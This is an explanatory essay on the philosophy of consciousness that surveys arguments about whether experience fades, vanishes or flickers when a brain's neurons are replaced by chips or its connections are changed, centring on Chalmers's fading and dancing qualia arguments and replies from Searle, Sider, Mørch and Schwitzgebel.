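# Can consciousness fade or flicker when a system's parts or connections change?

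## What does it mean for consciousness to fade, flicker or stop?

Philosophers of mind disagree about what a conscious system needs in order to stay conscious. One way to test their answers is to imagine changing the system a little at a time and to ask, after each change, what its experience is like and whether any is left. Surgeons might replace a person's neurons with silicon chips one by one, connect the person's brain to other brains with a cable, or cut the fibres that join its two halves. Surgeons have cut these fibres in real patients, but the other operations are science fiction. The answers depend on what consciousness is, what losing it would involve, and whether a system is conscious on its own or partly because of its surroundings.

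### Experience, and experience had together

The word "consciousness" has several meanings, and here it means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. The usual formulation comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What is it like to be a bat?*, which says that an organism is conscious when "there is something it is like to be that organism". A person with a headache meets this condition, and a brick presumably does not. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache.

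Readers who find the formula unclear can use examples instead. Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy paper *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* lists sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams as clear cases. Its clear non-cases include the release of growth hormone and intentions a person has but isn't currently thinking about. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the clear cases share and the non-cases lack.

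Phenomenal consciousness differs from what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, explain that a state is access-conscious when its content is available for verbal report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. The two normally go together. Someone who consciously sees a red book can also say that it is there and pick it up. But access concerns what a state does rather than how it feels, so one can at least imagine a being that reports red books perfectly and feels nothing. In the hardest cases of fading, someone goes on talking about bright colours while their experience of those colours is perhaps fading.

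A person can also have several experiences together. In the example that opens *Three Models of Phenomenal Unity*, a person hears a seagull crying, sees a boat in the distance and has a slight headache. There is something it is like to have each experience, and something it is like to have them all at once. Bayne and Chalmers call two states phenomenally unified when the subject experiences them jointly, and they suggest that everything a person experiences at a given moment may belong to one encompassing state. Unified experiences do not have to concern the same object or region of space. A melancholy mood, for example, has no location but can still be unified with the sight of the boat. Unified experiences also do not have to come from a single area of the brain.

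Hedda Hassel Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, calls a system conscious only when it is conscious as a whole. A crowd contains many conscious people, but few would say the crowd has an experience of its own. A neuron in the right part of the brain belongs to something conscious but, on the usual assumption, has no experience itself. A system can therefore stop being conscious in this sense without experience disappearing from the place it occupies. Its parts may each have some experience, or the system may now belong to something larger that is conscious.

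Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a subject's experiences must be unified. Descartes and Kant thought they must be, Nagel thought that unity could break down in patients with split brains, and Daniel Dennett has held that much of the apparent unity is an illusion. Bayne and Chalmers defend the thesis that, necessarily, all of a subject's conscious states at a time are unified, though they say they are not certain of it. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) objects that the thesis is vague until someone defines "subject", and that every plausible definition makes it trivially true. The objection is strongest for divided brains, because anyone who counts subjects by counting unified experiences will find two subjects in a disunified brain, which makes the thesis true by definition.

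### Four outcomes

When someone alters a conscious system, its experience may stay as rich as it was. It may also fade gradually. For example, colours may pale, similar shades may become indistinguishable, or the visual field may narrow. Experience may instead vanish suddenly, with full experience before the change and none after it. Or it may flicker, repeatedly disappearing and returning, or repeatedly changing and changing back.

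Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives two examples of fading experience, falling asleep and moving back in thought along the evolutionary chain from people to trilobites. He points out that in both cases the system's functioning declines along with its experience. A drowsy person, for instance, does not believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Nobody disputes that experience can fade in this way, only whether it could fade while everything the system does, including what it says about its own experience, stays the same.

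A faded experience is still an experience. A barely noticeable twinge is felt just as definitely as a migraine, so a series of ever fainter twinges does not by itself show how a system goes from feeling something to feeling nothing.

Consciousness can flicker only if the change that affects it can be reversed. Chalmers imagines a switch between a piece of brain and its replacement, and observes that if a single replacement could abolish a field of experience, an experimenter could make the field blink in and out on demand. If the replacement only dulled experience, the same switch would take it from vivid to tepid and back. Flickering is therefore less of an alternative to fading and vanishing than persistence is, since repeating any reversible change that dims or extinguishes experience will make it flicker. It deserves separate attention because the states before and after the change occur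 a second apart in the same subject, who is in the best possible position to compare them.

### Experience and survival

Whether someone is still conscious after their neurons are replaced is a separate question from whether they are still the same person, though the two are often confused. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents gradual neuron replacement as the Ship of Theseus applied to the brain. The Ship of Theseus is an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners replace its planks one by one, but the replacement argument is about whether the resulting brain is conscious. A replaced brain might have experiences as rich as the original's and belong to someone new, and a person in dreamless sleep is presumably the same person with no experience at all.

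Chalmers keeps questions about consciousness separate from questions about personal identity by limiting how much his switch replaces. He concedes that if it replaced half of the brain at once, an opponent could reasonably say that flipping it creates a new person, and it wouldn't be odd for a new person not to notice a change. So he replaces only a tenth of the system, though he thinks 20 or 25 percent might be safe. The arguments about fading and flickering then depend only on whether there is experience and what it is like, so they don't need a theory of personal identity.

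### Changing the parts and changing the connections

Functional organisation is what distinguishes replacing a neuron with a chip from running a cable to another brain. Chalmers defines it as the abstract pattern of causal interaction among a system's components, and perhaps between them and the system's inputs and outputs. He says that specifying a functional organisation requires a number of components, a number of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components, together with rules for the outputs. The specification does not include what the components are made of.

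A toy system with two parts, each either on or off, illustrates functional organisation. At every tick of a clock, the left part copies what the right part was doing at the previous tick, and the right part does the opposite of what the left part was doing. A lamp lights when both parts are on, which happens once every four ticks. Two relays can follow these rules, and so can two people pressing buttons, in which case the relays and the people have the same functional organisation.

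A brain has such an organisation at many levels of detail. At a very coarse level, one could treat it as two components, the left and right hemispheres. Chalmers means a level fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of individual neurons probably suffices. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organisation at that level and are in corresponding states at the time in question. The second condition rules out cases like Chalmers's sleeping twin, who might otherwise count as sharing his organisation but does not share his experiences.

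Replacing a neuron with a chip that does exactly what the neuron did changes one of the brain's parts but preserves its functional organisation. Connecting the brain to something outside it with a cable leaves every neuron as it was, but extends the pattern of dependence beyond the brain. If signals reach the brain through the cable, they will change its activity, so any change in experience has an ordinary explanation. The puzzling question is whether a connection that changes nothing inside the brain could still change what the person feels.

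### Suffocation and the tallest person in the room

Mørch gives the example of people in a room who lose consciousness soon after the oxygen is removed. Their consciousness depends on their surroundings only causally. The lack of oxygen damages their brains, and that damage is directly responsible for the loss. If the oxygen could somehow be removed without affecting their brains, they would stay conscious.

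Someone can lose the property of being the tallest person in a room because a taller person walks in. Nothing has happened to the first person's body, and no signal has had to reach it. The property depends constitutively on the surroundings, meaning that other people's heights are part of what it is to be the tallest. The loss is immediate, even if the room is very large and the newcomer is far away.

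Height is an intrinsic property because a person has it regardless of who else is around, while being the tallest person in the room is extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives David Lewis's way of drawing the distinction, which is that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but differ in their extrinsic ones when their surroundings differ. By this test, an object's mass is intrinsic and its weight is not, since the same object weighs less on the Moon. The entry also gives the standard example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died, although his death was not in itself a change in her.

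Most people's intuition, and Mørch's starting point, is that a change outside a conscious system can affect its experience only by changing something inside it. Losing consciousness would then always be like suffocating, which involves a change in the body, and never like becoming a widow, which requires only that a spouse die. If that is right, a cable that doesn't change the brain doesn't change experience either.

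Some philosophers deny that consciousness is intrinsic. Externalists about consciousness, such as Fred Dretske, hold that it depends partly on a being's history or its relation to its environment. Theodore Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, gives a more general reason. All of a house except one window would have been a house if the window had never existed. Because the window does exist, the rest is only a large part of a house; otherwise every house would contain a multitude of houses. Whether something is a house therefore depends on what else is attached to it, and Sider thinks the same is true of being conscious.

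Sider's example, adapted from Trenton Merricks, concerns Mary, who has lost her right index finger, and Martha, who is exactly like her but still has hers. Martha-minus is all of Martha except that finger. It matches Mary, who is conscious, atom for atom, including the brain. If Martha-minus is also conscious, there are at least two conscious beings in Martha's chair, and the same reasoning applied to her other fingers or to single atoms gives thousands. If Martha-minus is not conscious, two perfect duplicates differ in consciousness, and only the attached finger can explain the difference. Sider concludes that Martha-minus is not conscious. He adds that if the rest of the world were removed, what remained would plausibly be conscious, since it would have a working brain and would not be part of a larger conscious thing.

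Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, finds it incredible that one atom in a finger could decide whether a being is conscious. Sider answers that Martha-minus has everything that consciousness requires of a thing intrinsically, a property he calls "consciousness*", and lacks consciousness itself only on a technicality. Merricks replies that thousands of beings with the whole felt side of consciousness are then still in the chair, and Sider has merely declined to call them conscious. A person could not even tell by introspection which of the two properties she had.

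Merricks seems to be right about this, which makes Sider's view much less alarming than it sounds. On Sider's account, if Mary's finger is sewn back on, the word "conscious" no longer applies to the object that used to be the whole of her, but no experience ends. For experience to flicker when somebody plugs in a cable, the feeling itself would have to depend on the surroundings, as being the tallest person does, and that is a far stronger claim. Mørch argues that integrated information theory, which allows only the most integrated of several overlapping systems to be conscious, is committed to this claim. She does not regard that as a refutation. She thinks almost any theory that keeps consciousness intrinsic must accept either that conscious systems overlap or that consciousness is not made up of anything more basic.

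### What a theory has to answer

Philosophers consider outlandish cases because theories of consciousness that agree about ordinary brains can disagree completely about altered ones. Chalmers compares these cases to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which quantum mechanics seems to leave a cat neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. Every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for the cat, and some do so better than others, though the thought experiment doesn't prove any of them correct.

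*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine* presents the simplest version of the replacement argument as an induction. Replacing one part of the brain with a chip makes a negligible difference, so consciousness stays the same, and the same is true of each further replacement until the whole brain is silicon. Someone who thinks the silicon brain feels nothing must either find a step at which experience vanished or say that many negligible losses added up to a total one. In the second case, they must also describe what it was like to be the person halfway through. A similar problem arises when connections change. If a surgeon joins two brains fibre by fibre, anyone who thinks two streams of experience become one has to say what happens to the two people in between.

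## What happens to experience as neurons are replaced one by one?

The idea of replacing a brain cell by cell comes from a dispute about whether computers can understand language. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions for handling the characters. The man runs the program but knows no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He thought brains understand because they have causal powers that programs lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the most common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese.

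Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, replied to Searle the same year. He imagined integrated circuits gradually replacing the cells in someone's brain, each with exactly the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn said, the person will probably keep talking just as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn found this conclusion astonishing and offered the example as an objection to Searle, not as a prediction. Later versions of the example concern what the person feels rather than what their words mean.

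Steven Savitt discussed a similar case in 1982, and Cuda (1985) used people in place of chips. Cuda's argument begins with a large pool of homunculi, or tiny imaginary people. Each knows a great deal about neurophysiology and carries a device that can read and change the state of a neuron. Cuda is arguing against physicalists who reject functionalism, the view that mental states depend on functional organisation, because it implies that such things as brain simulators made of water pipes are conscious. He doesn't claim to show that functionalism is true, and he doesn't address dualist criticisms of it.

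Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, reports that the artificial intelligence pioneer Hans Moravec expected conscious experience to stay the same as electronic neurons gradually replaced biological ones. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of the field, agreed and asked why anyone should suppose that a simulated brain is lying when it claims to be conscious. Özkural finds this persuasive but notes that experience might accompany the brain's electrical signals while being physically distinct from them, in which case a copy of the signals could lack the experience. Such a copy would be mistaken rather than lying when it claimed to be conscious, and much of the later argument is about whether such a mistake is possible.

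### Searle's patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle calls the scenario an old chestnut and says he doesn't know who thought of it first. In his version, a patient is slowly going blind because his brain is deteriorating. Doctors implant silicon chips in his visual cortex, and his sight returns. As the deterioration continues, they add more chips until no neurons remain. Searle asks readers to imagine this from the patient's point of view and describes three ways it might go.

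The patient's mental life might continue, with the same thoughts, memories and experiences as before. The chips would then produce experience as well as behaviour. Searle accepts that this is logically possible, but he thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He adds that his own view is an empirical claim, which nobody could establish a priori.

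The patient's experience might instead shrink while his behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, tell them that he sees a red object. If the doctors keep replacing neurons, his experience eventually shrinks to nothing, and his body still behaves as it always did.

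Or his mind might stay intact while he loses control of his body, until he is completely paralysed. He hears the doctors say that the chips are keeping his heart and lungs going, but that he is obviously brain dead and they might as well unplug the system. Searle points out that the same thing could happen without chips, to a person with severed motor nerves. He also says that patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome are completely paralysed but fully conscious.

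Searle gives the gradual vanishing of experience as one of three possibilities and never says which to expect, so Özkural overstates his position in taking him to believe that experience would vanish. Searle uses the cases to argue that consciousness and behaviour are independent. If the brain's capacity to cause experience is distinct from its capacity to cause movement, then experience can occur without behaviour, as in the paralysed patient, and behaviour can occur without experience, as in the patient who reports the red object. He concludes that philosophers who think the two are conceptually connected are wrong.

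Searle's thought experiment works well against anyone who defines the mind by outward behaviour, but it doesn't settle what would happen if the chips also copied the brain's inner workings. Searle suggests that the patient could lose consciousness because the regions responsible for it, perhaps including the reticular formation in the brainstem, deteriorate while the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the whole nervous system. A device can produce the right output for every input without matching a brain neuron by neuron. The patient who reports the red object may therefore have a quite different functional organisation from his original one, in which case a functionalist has no reason to expect his experience to stay the same.

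### From a person to Robot

Chalmers closes this gap by stipulating that the replacement preserves the brain's functional organisation at every step. He defends his principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. If the principle is true, a brain's chemistry matters to experience only because it helps determine how the brain's parts affect one another.

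Opponents of the principle usually appeal to strange examples. Ned Block imagined the population of China organising itself to realise the functional organisation of a brain, and found it bizarre to think a group mind would result. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd for a mass of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons to produce a mind, and yet it does. Neither side can persuade the other with its intuitions. Chalmers hopes that the intermediate cases between a brain and its silicon copy will settle the disagreement, because intuitions about those cases are less evenly balanced.

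Philosophers call the supposed absence of experience in a functional isomorph "absent qualia". The argument assumes that absent qualia are possible and tries to derive something unbelievable:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, called Robot, has no experience.
2. A series of small replacements leads from the person to Robot, and the functional organisation is the same all the way along.
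3. Somewhere in the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades.
4. It doesn't disappear suddenly, because that would take a kind of discontinuity found nowhere else in nature.
5. It doesn't fade, because a rational, conscious being in the middle of the series would then be wrong about everything it was experiencing.
6. So the supposition is false, and Robot is conscious.

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, reduces this argument to two premises, that if absent qualia are possible then so are fading qualia, and that fading qualia aren't possible. His version is easier to remember, but it leaves the fourth step unstated, and the first premise depends on that step.

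First, the surgeons replace a single neuron with a chip that does the same job. Tiny transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that reach it into a digital signal, the chip computes on that signal, and effectors convert the result back into the right electrical and chemical outputs. Next, the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can communicate digitally, so the surgeons remove the transducers and effectors between them. As the patch of silicon grows, chemistry remains only at its edges, and by the end it no longer plays an essential part. If other cells, such as the glia that surround and support neurons, also contribute to the brain's processing, Chalmers counts them as components and replaces them too.

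Each surviving neuron receives the same signals at the same moments as it would have if its neighbours had not been replaced, so it also fires at the same moments. The muscles therefore receive the same commands, and everyone in the series, from the original person to Robot, does and says the same things in the same circumstances.

### Why experience would not vanish at a single step

Chalmers thinks a field of experience could vanish with the replacement of a single neuron only if there were "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature" of a kind found nowhere else. The point at which it vanished would also be arbitrary, because there is no obvious reason for experience to end when the brain is half silicon rather than a quarter, or at one neuron rather than the next. Surgeons could also replace the critical neuron a little at a time, and then a few molecules would make the difference between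 a full visual field and nothing.

In the nonlinear systems that physicists study, a tiny change in one quantity can produce an enormous change in another. Chalmers answers that the dependence is still continuous, so the second quantity is between its extremes at some values of the first, however steep the curve. If experience depended on neurons in this way, there would be intermediate cases with intermediate experiences, so the comparison supports fading rather than sudden disappearance. These systems usually get their sensitivity from many gradual dependencies acting together, and he says that continuous dependencies can't add up to a discontinuous one. This is mathematically true for any finite chain of them, since a continuous function of a continuous function is continuous.

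Chalmers acknowledges that this makes sudden disappearance implausible but not impossible. He is relying on the fundamental laws known so far, and a law connecting brains to experience might be different. Some philosophers think consciousness must have a sharp boundary somewhere, whatever the physics, so sudden disappearance will seem less strange to them.

### Joe at the basketball game

The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans, with a throbbing headache, smelling junk food and watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. He then imagines Joe, who is at the same game but halfway along the series to Robot. Joe's experience has faded a long way but has not disappeared.

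Joe's experience of the game could have faded in many ways. He may see pale pink where the original person sees bright red, or everything may have darkened almost to black. Shades that used to look different now look the same to him, the noise of the crowd is a distant rumble, and his headache is a very mild twinge. Some brightness and detail has to be lost before the end, because if every shade and distinction survived until one moment and then vanished together, experience would have disappeared suddenly instead of fading.

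Joe is a functional isomorph of the original person, so he talks about the vivid red uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache. If asked, he insists that he can see many subtly different reds. He can sort lights of slightly different wavelengths as well as anyone, although the colours look alike to him. If judgement is a matter of how a system functions, he sincerely judges that his experience is rich, and he can never find out otherwise, because he shares every process he could use to check with someone whose experience really is rich.

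Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious, rational being could be so wrong about its own experience. He is more willing to accept the same error in Robot, since if Robot has no experience then "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Joe does have experience, and he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Ordinarily, people who are paying attention and thinking clearly can usually judge their experience accurately. If Joe were possible, his thoughts would fail to match his experience in a way that nobody has seen in a healthy mind.

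Some patients who have gone blind deny it and claim to see, and they seem to make the same mistake as Joe. Chalmers sets them aside because something has gone wrong with the way they form beliefs, and a person in that condition might believe anything. Joe shows no sign of confabulation or faulty inference. The argument therefore requires only that no rational system with unimpaired mechanisms could be so massively mistaken. The fifth step also depends on how far we should trust even a healthy person's introspection.

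### Why there is no room for horror

Searle's patient offers a way to avoid this conclusion. He knows that he is going blind but can't make his mouth say so. If experience faded like that, nobody would have to be wrong about their own experience.

Chalmers argues that if the chips preserve the functional organisation, there is "no room" in the system for the patient's new beliefs. After the operation, the patient is amazed, wants to cry out, and believes that he can't see. These states are all new, so unless mental states can change without a change in the brain, something in the brain must have changed to produce them. The surviving neurons can't explain the new states, because they are doing just what they did when the patient believed that he could see. The chips are doing what the neurons they replaced would have done, and Searle is unlikely to say that silicon causes the patient's horror.

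The size of the change in experience matters too. Chalmers allows that it might just seem plausible for a switch from neurons to silicon to turn a few experiences from red to blue. It is less plausible that the switch would turn the thought "this is a nice basketball game" into "I'm trapped in a horror film." If thoughts could change that much while every process in the brain went on as before, the rules connecting thoughts to brains would be completely arbitrary.

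This seems right about functional isomorphs, but it doesn't show that Searle described something incoherent. If the chips reproduce only the patient's outward behaviour, the surviving neurons may be active in new ways that could support his amazement. But then the patient no longer has the functional organisation he started with, so his blindness is no evidence against organisational invariance. Chalmers likewise calls the case where the patient ends up paralysed irrelevant to the principle, since silicon that leaves someone unable to move has not duplicated the organisation of his brain.

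He deals in a similar way with the objection that no chip could do what a neuron does, perhaps because what neurons do isn't computable. If so, silicon isomorphs can't exist, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. He also isn't worried that the surgery is technically out of reach. Gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to accept the principle for those systems and deny it for all others.

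### Why it is not a sorites

An argument that proceeds by tiny steps invites suspicion. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so repeating the step apparently proves that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites. They agree that something is wrong with it but disagree about what.

Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites. A sorites works by ignoring the cases in the middle, where it is unclear whether there is still a heap. Chalmers accepts that there may be a continuum between full experience and none, and he examines the middle of it. He rejects Joe because a rational being would be wildly wrong about its own experience, and that reason would be just as good if someone described Joe without mentioning a series.

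The defence is fair, but it doesn't cover the simple induction from one harmless chip to a whole silicon brain, which is a sorites argument. The basketball game example differs from that induction because it gives an independent reason to think that nobody could be in Joe's position.

### From chips to people

Chalmers extends the argument beyond silicon to isomorphs of any shape, size or material, provided that a series of cases with the same functional organisation connects them to a conscious brain. For example, tiny homunculi could replace the neurons one at a time. They could also be people of normal size outside the head, connected to the body by radio. The end of this series is much like Block's population of China, and the same question arises about the intermediate cases. If the population feels nothing, then one of those cases is someone like Joe.

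The series can continue after people have taken over the work of the neurons. Each person can take on the work of several neurons, writing down the state of each one, until a single person does everything by going from record to record and updating the marks on paper. This is very nearly Searle's Chinese room, and Chalmers concludes that the system would still be conscious so long as the marks preserve the causal organisation of the original brain.

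Chalmers doesn't expect the person with the paper to feel the system's headache. That person is "a sort of causal facilitator", who makes the system's states follow one another in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers later described the Chinese room as two mental systems in the same physical space, the operator's and that of the organisation the operator keeps running. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who is sympathetic to Searle, finds this very implausible. He imagines a room the size of India, with the inhabitants carrying out the steps, and can't believe that their activity would produce a disembodied understanding that didn't affect their own consciousness.

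One can also run the argument backwards. A person who is sure that marks on paper feel nothing can take the series as proof that someone in it is like Joe. Logic doesn't favour either direction, so the choice depends on whether it is harder to believe that a pile of paper has a headache or that a rational person is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Silicon neurons are the easier case for Chalmers because few people are as sure that a chip in the right place couldn't contribute to experience.

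### The switch

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might see blue where the original person sees red, a possibility philosophers call "inverted qualia". The fading argument can't exclude this, because the systems in the middle of such a series wouldn't be badly mistaken about anything. Their colours might shift gradually from red towards blue but stay as bright and as distinct from one another as before, so they would be correct when they claimed to see vivid colours and fine differences between shades.

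Chalmers therefore has a second argument, which he considers much stronger. Suppose that a person sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue. Between them are nine systems in which 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to 90 percent of the brain is silicon, so it takes ten steps to get from the person to the isomorph. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. So however experience changes along the series, at least two neighbouring systems, no more than a tenth of the brain apart, must have experiences different enough that one person who had both would notice the difference.

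He imagines that he is one member of this pair and calls the other Bill. For simplicity, he sees red and Bill sees blue, although a smaller difference would do. The only physical difference between them is that one circuit is made of neurons in his head and of silicon in Bill's.

In the thought experiment, surgeons now build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. Both circuits can receive signals from the rest of the brain all the time, so their states keep pace with each other, but only one sends signals back. At first this is the neural circuit. The silicon circuit has no effect on Chalmers's processing, so he presumably still sees a red apple. When somebody flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over and the neural circuit stops sending signals back. Chalmers is now the same as Bill in every respect that could matter, and Bill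 sees blue, so the apple must now look blue to Chalmers. If somebody flips the switch back, it looks red again, and flipping the switch repeatedly makes his experience alternate between the two colours.

He won't notice, even if he is staring at the apple and thinking of nothing else while his experience of it changes from red to blue and back. The two circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the rest of the brain does what it would have done if nobody had touched the switch. He doesn't start, remark that something strange is going on, or lose his focus. Nothing in his brain could produce the judgement that the apple has changed colour, just as nothing in the brain of Searle's patient could produce horror.

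Chalmers thinks an opponent might accept Joe's case but would find the switch case far harder to accept. Joe is out of touch with his experience, but nothing dramatic happens to him at any particular moment, whereas the person with the switch doesn't notice a striking, instant change in experience. The switch argument also counts against absent qualia, because anyone who thinks silicon brains have no experience must expect a noticeable loss somewhere along the ten steps, and the surgeons can install the switch there.

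One possible reply is that people often miss large changes in what they see, which psychologists call change blindness. *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, a paper that restates Chalmers's arguments, answers that people can notice these changes even though they often don't. Somebody told to watch the right part of the picture will see it change. The person with the switch is already attending to the colour of the apple, and no instruction could help him notice the change. Özkural suggests a different explanation for why a copied brain would report no change. He expects its experience to have a different "texture" and its memories to come back in the new texture too, leaving it nothing to compare. That may be plausible when the entire brain is new, but it is less convincing when at least nine tenths of the brain is as it was a second ago, unless the swapped circuit also holds the memory of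 the colour.

### Whether it could be happening already

Chalmers also raises a worry about ordinary brains, whose molecules move and whose atoms are replaced while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. Evolution would have made neurons' functional properties fairly robust, because survival depends on them, but there would have been no selection pressure to keep their other properties constant. If experience depends on those other properties, everyone's qualia may be dancing all the time without anyone knowing. People normally dismiss this idea because they assume they would notice a significant change in their experience, but anyone who accepts the dancing apple has given up that assumption.

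He also says that the only principled place to draw a line is at the functional level, which is less convincing. A philosopher who thinks that experience depends on the chemistry of neurons can reply that the body replaces its molecules with others of the same kinds, whereas the surgeon's switch replaces the chemistry altogether. This view gives no particular reason to expect qualia to dance in a normal brain. But the philosopher would have to rely on a theory about chemistry to believe that his own experience is steady, because the fact that it seems steady to him would no longer be evidence that it is.

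Somebody could in principle perform the experiment, but Chalmers sees little point because he thinks everyone already knows the outcome: the subject will report a constant shade of red. He thinks the result would leave him more convinced than ever that functional organisation determines qualia, and that others would find the evidence hard to dispute. Yet the subject's functional organisation guarantees that he would give the same report even if his colour experience had switched back and forth. Both sides therefore predict the same report, so it can't support either. Chalmers's conclusion depends on the assumption that an attentive person would notice such a change, which the experiment doesn't test.

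### Loopholes

The switch can't rule out every difference in experience between isomorphs. There may be nine shades between dark red and a very slightly darker red, with each shade indistinguishable from the next. Ten unnoticeable steps would then cover the distance, so a very mild inversion could go undetected. Chalmers doubts that the laws of nature would allow small inversions but not large ones. He also points out that colour experience probably depends much more on some parts of the brain than on others. If it depends on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could replace that whole area at once while leaving most of the brain alone, and even the mildest noticeable inversion would then have to happen in a single flip of the switch.

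*What Panpsychists Should Reject* builds this improvement into the argument from the start. It distinguishes all the neural activity that an experience of red requires from the part that makes the experience one of red rather than another colour. The surgeons replace only that part with a silicon duplicate. If the brain's material determines which colour a person sees, this replacement should change the colour, so the argument doesn't need to count steps.

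Speed and history raise other difficulties. A silicon circuit that runs a thousand times faster than a brain can't take over part of that brain's work, and a single person with a pile of paper is far too slow to do so. Chalmers answers that one can run the experiment on a version of the system with its speed adjusted, which leaves open at most that speed alone inverts qualia. It is also conceivable that a person sees green because he was born in the Southern Hemisphere, while an exact physical twin born in the North sees red, and the experiment can't test this because no switch can change where someone was born. But the distant past would then have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain, and Chalmers sees little reason to believe that it does.

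Someone might accept the argument for the apple at the centre of attention but reject it for the unattended edge of the visual field. Chalmers finds this extremely unsatisfying, because experience would then depend on functional organisation where a person is attending and on something else where he isn't. A green patch at the edge would presumably have to turn red whenever he looked at it.

### What follows if the arguments work

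Both arguments concern what is possible given the actual laws of nature. Chalmers agrees with Searle that one can coherently imagine a silicon brain that feels nothing. But one can also coherently imagine a world without relativity, and that is no evidence against the theory. So Searle's claim that the patient's shrinking experience is perfectly conceivable doesn't contradict organisational invariance.

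The arguments can't show that absent or inverted qualia are logically impossible, for two reasons. First, the cases of Joe and the dancing apple are intelligible, however unlikely. Second, even if they were contradictory, it would follow only that if one system with a given functional organisation has a certain experience, then every system with that organisation has it. To conclude that Robot is conscious, we would also need to know that the original person is, which is a fact about the world that we can't establish by logic alone.

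Chalmers calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. Functional organisation determines experience by natural law, roughly as mass determines gravitational attraction, but experience need not be the same thing as functional organisation. A physicalist can accept this, and so can a dualist who thinks that experience is a further feature of the world. The principle implies that functional isomorphs have the same kind of experience, but it leaves out most of what a theory of consciousness should explain, including which kinds of organisation produce experience and why a particular organisation produces the look of red.

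He presents all of this as an argument from plausibility, since proof is rarely available in this area. Nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. The thought experiments show that an opponent who still thinks absent qualia are possible must accept either that someone like Joe is possible or that experience can disappear suddenly.

Panpsychists may have to reject organisational invariance, the principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. They hold that consciousness, or something from which it arises, belongs to the basic entities of physics, and Chalmers himself has shown sympathy for this view. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* argues that the view conflicts with organisational invariance. If experience depends on the inner nature of particles, then a neuron and a silicon chip should contribute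 differently to what a person feels, because their particles differ in number and arrangement. If they make the same contribution, the nature of the particles seems to play no part in determining which experience the person has.

A panpsychist could instead hold the weaker principle that isomorphs share only the structure of their experience. The shades of color that two isomorphs experience could then differ, as long as the relations among the shades were the same in both. If surgeons switched a person from one set of shades to the other, the person could not tell the sets apart by how they looked and would behave the same way throughout. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* objects that it is then unclear in what sense the two sets are different experiences.

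## Would anyone notice if experience were fading?

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a rational person who is paying attention can't be badly wrong about his own experience. Without that assumption, Joe may be possible, and so may the man with the switch who doesn't notice his apple changing colour.

Schwitzgebel has long argued that introspection (attending to one's own experience) is unreliable even about what one is experiencing now. But his main objection to Chalmers would apply even if ordinary people were very good at introspection.

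### The audience problem

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the argument needs to persuade someone who suspects that the chemistry of neurons matters and is undecided about whether Robot, the silicon copy of a brain, is conscious. Anyone who already believes that such a copy is conscious doesn't need the argument. Robot will say that it sees vivid reds, since it says whatever the original person would have said. The undecided person can't count this as good evidence, because if she did, she would have her answer without imagining any surgery. But Joe, whose brain is only partly silicon, says the same things as Robot, and the same pattern of signals produces his words, so it is hard to see why she should believe him.

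Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) call this kind of difficulty an "audience problem" in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. The people who need the argument doubt that a partly silicon brain's reports reveal its experience, and that doubt also undermines the argument.

Everyone in the series from the human being to Robot gives the same report, so the reports can't show where to stop trusting them. The undecided person trusts the human being's report but not Robot's. She could extend her trust towards Robot or her distrust towards the human being, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer either. Suppose experience would run out when 60 percent of the neurons were gone. If she distrusts the report at 60 percent, she can hardly be confident in the one at 59 percent, where experience would be faint.

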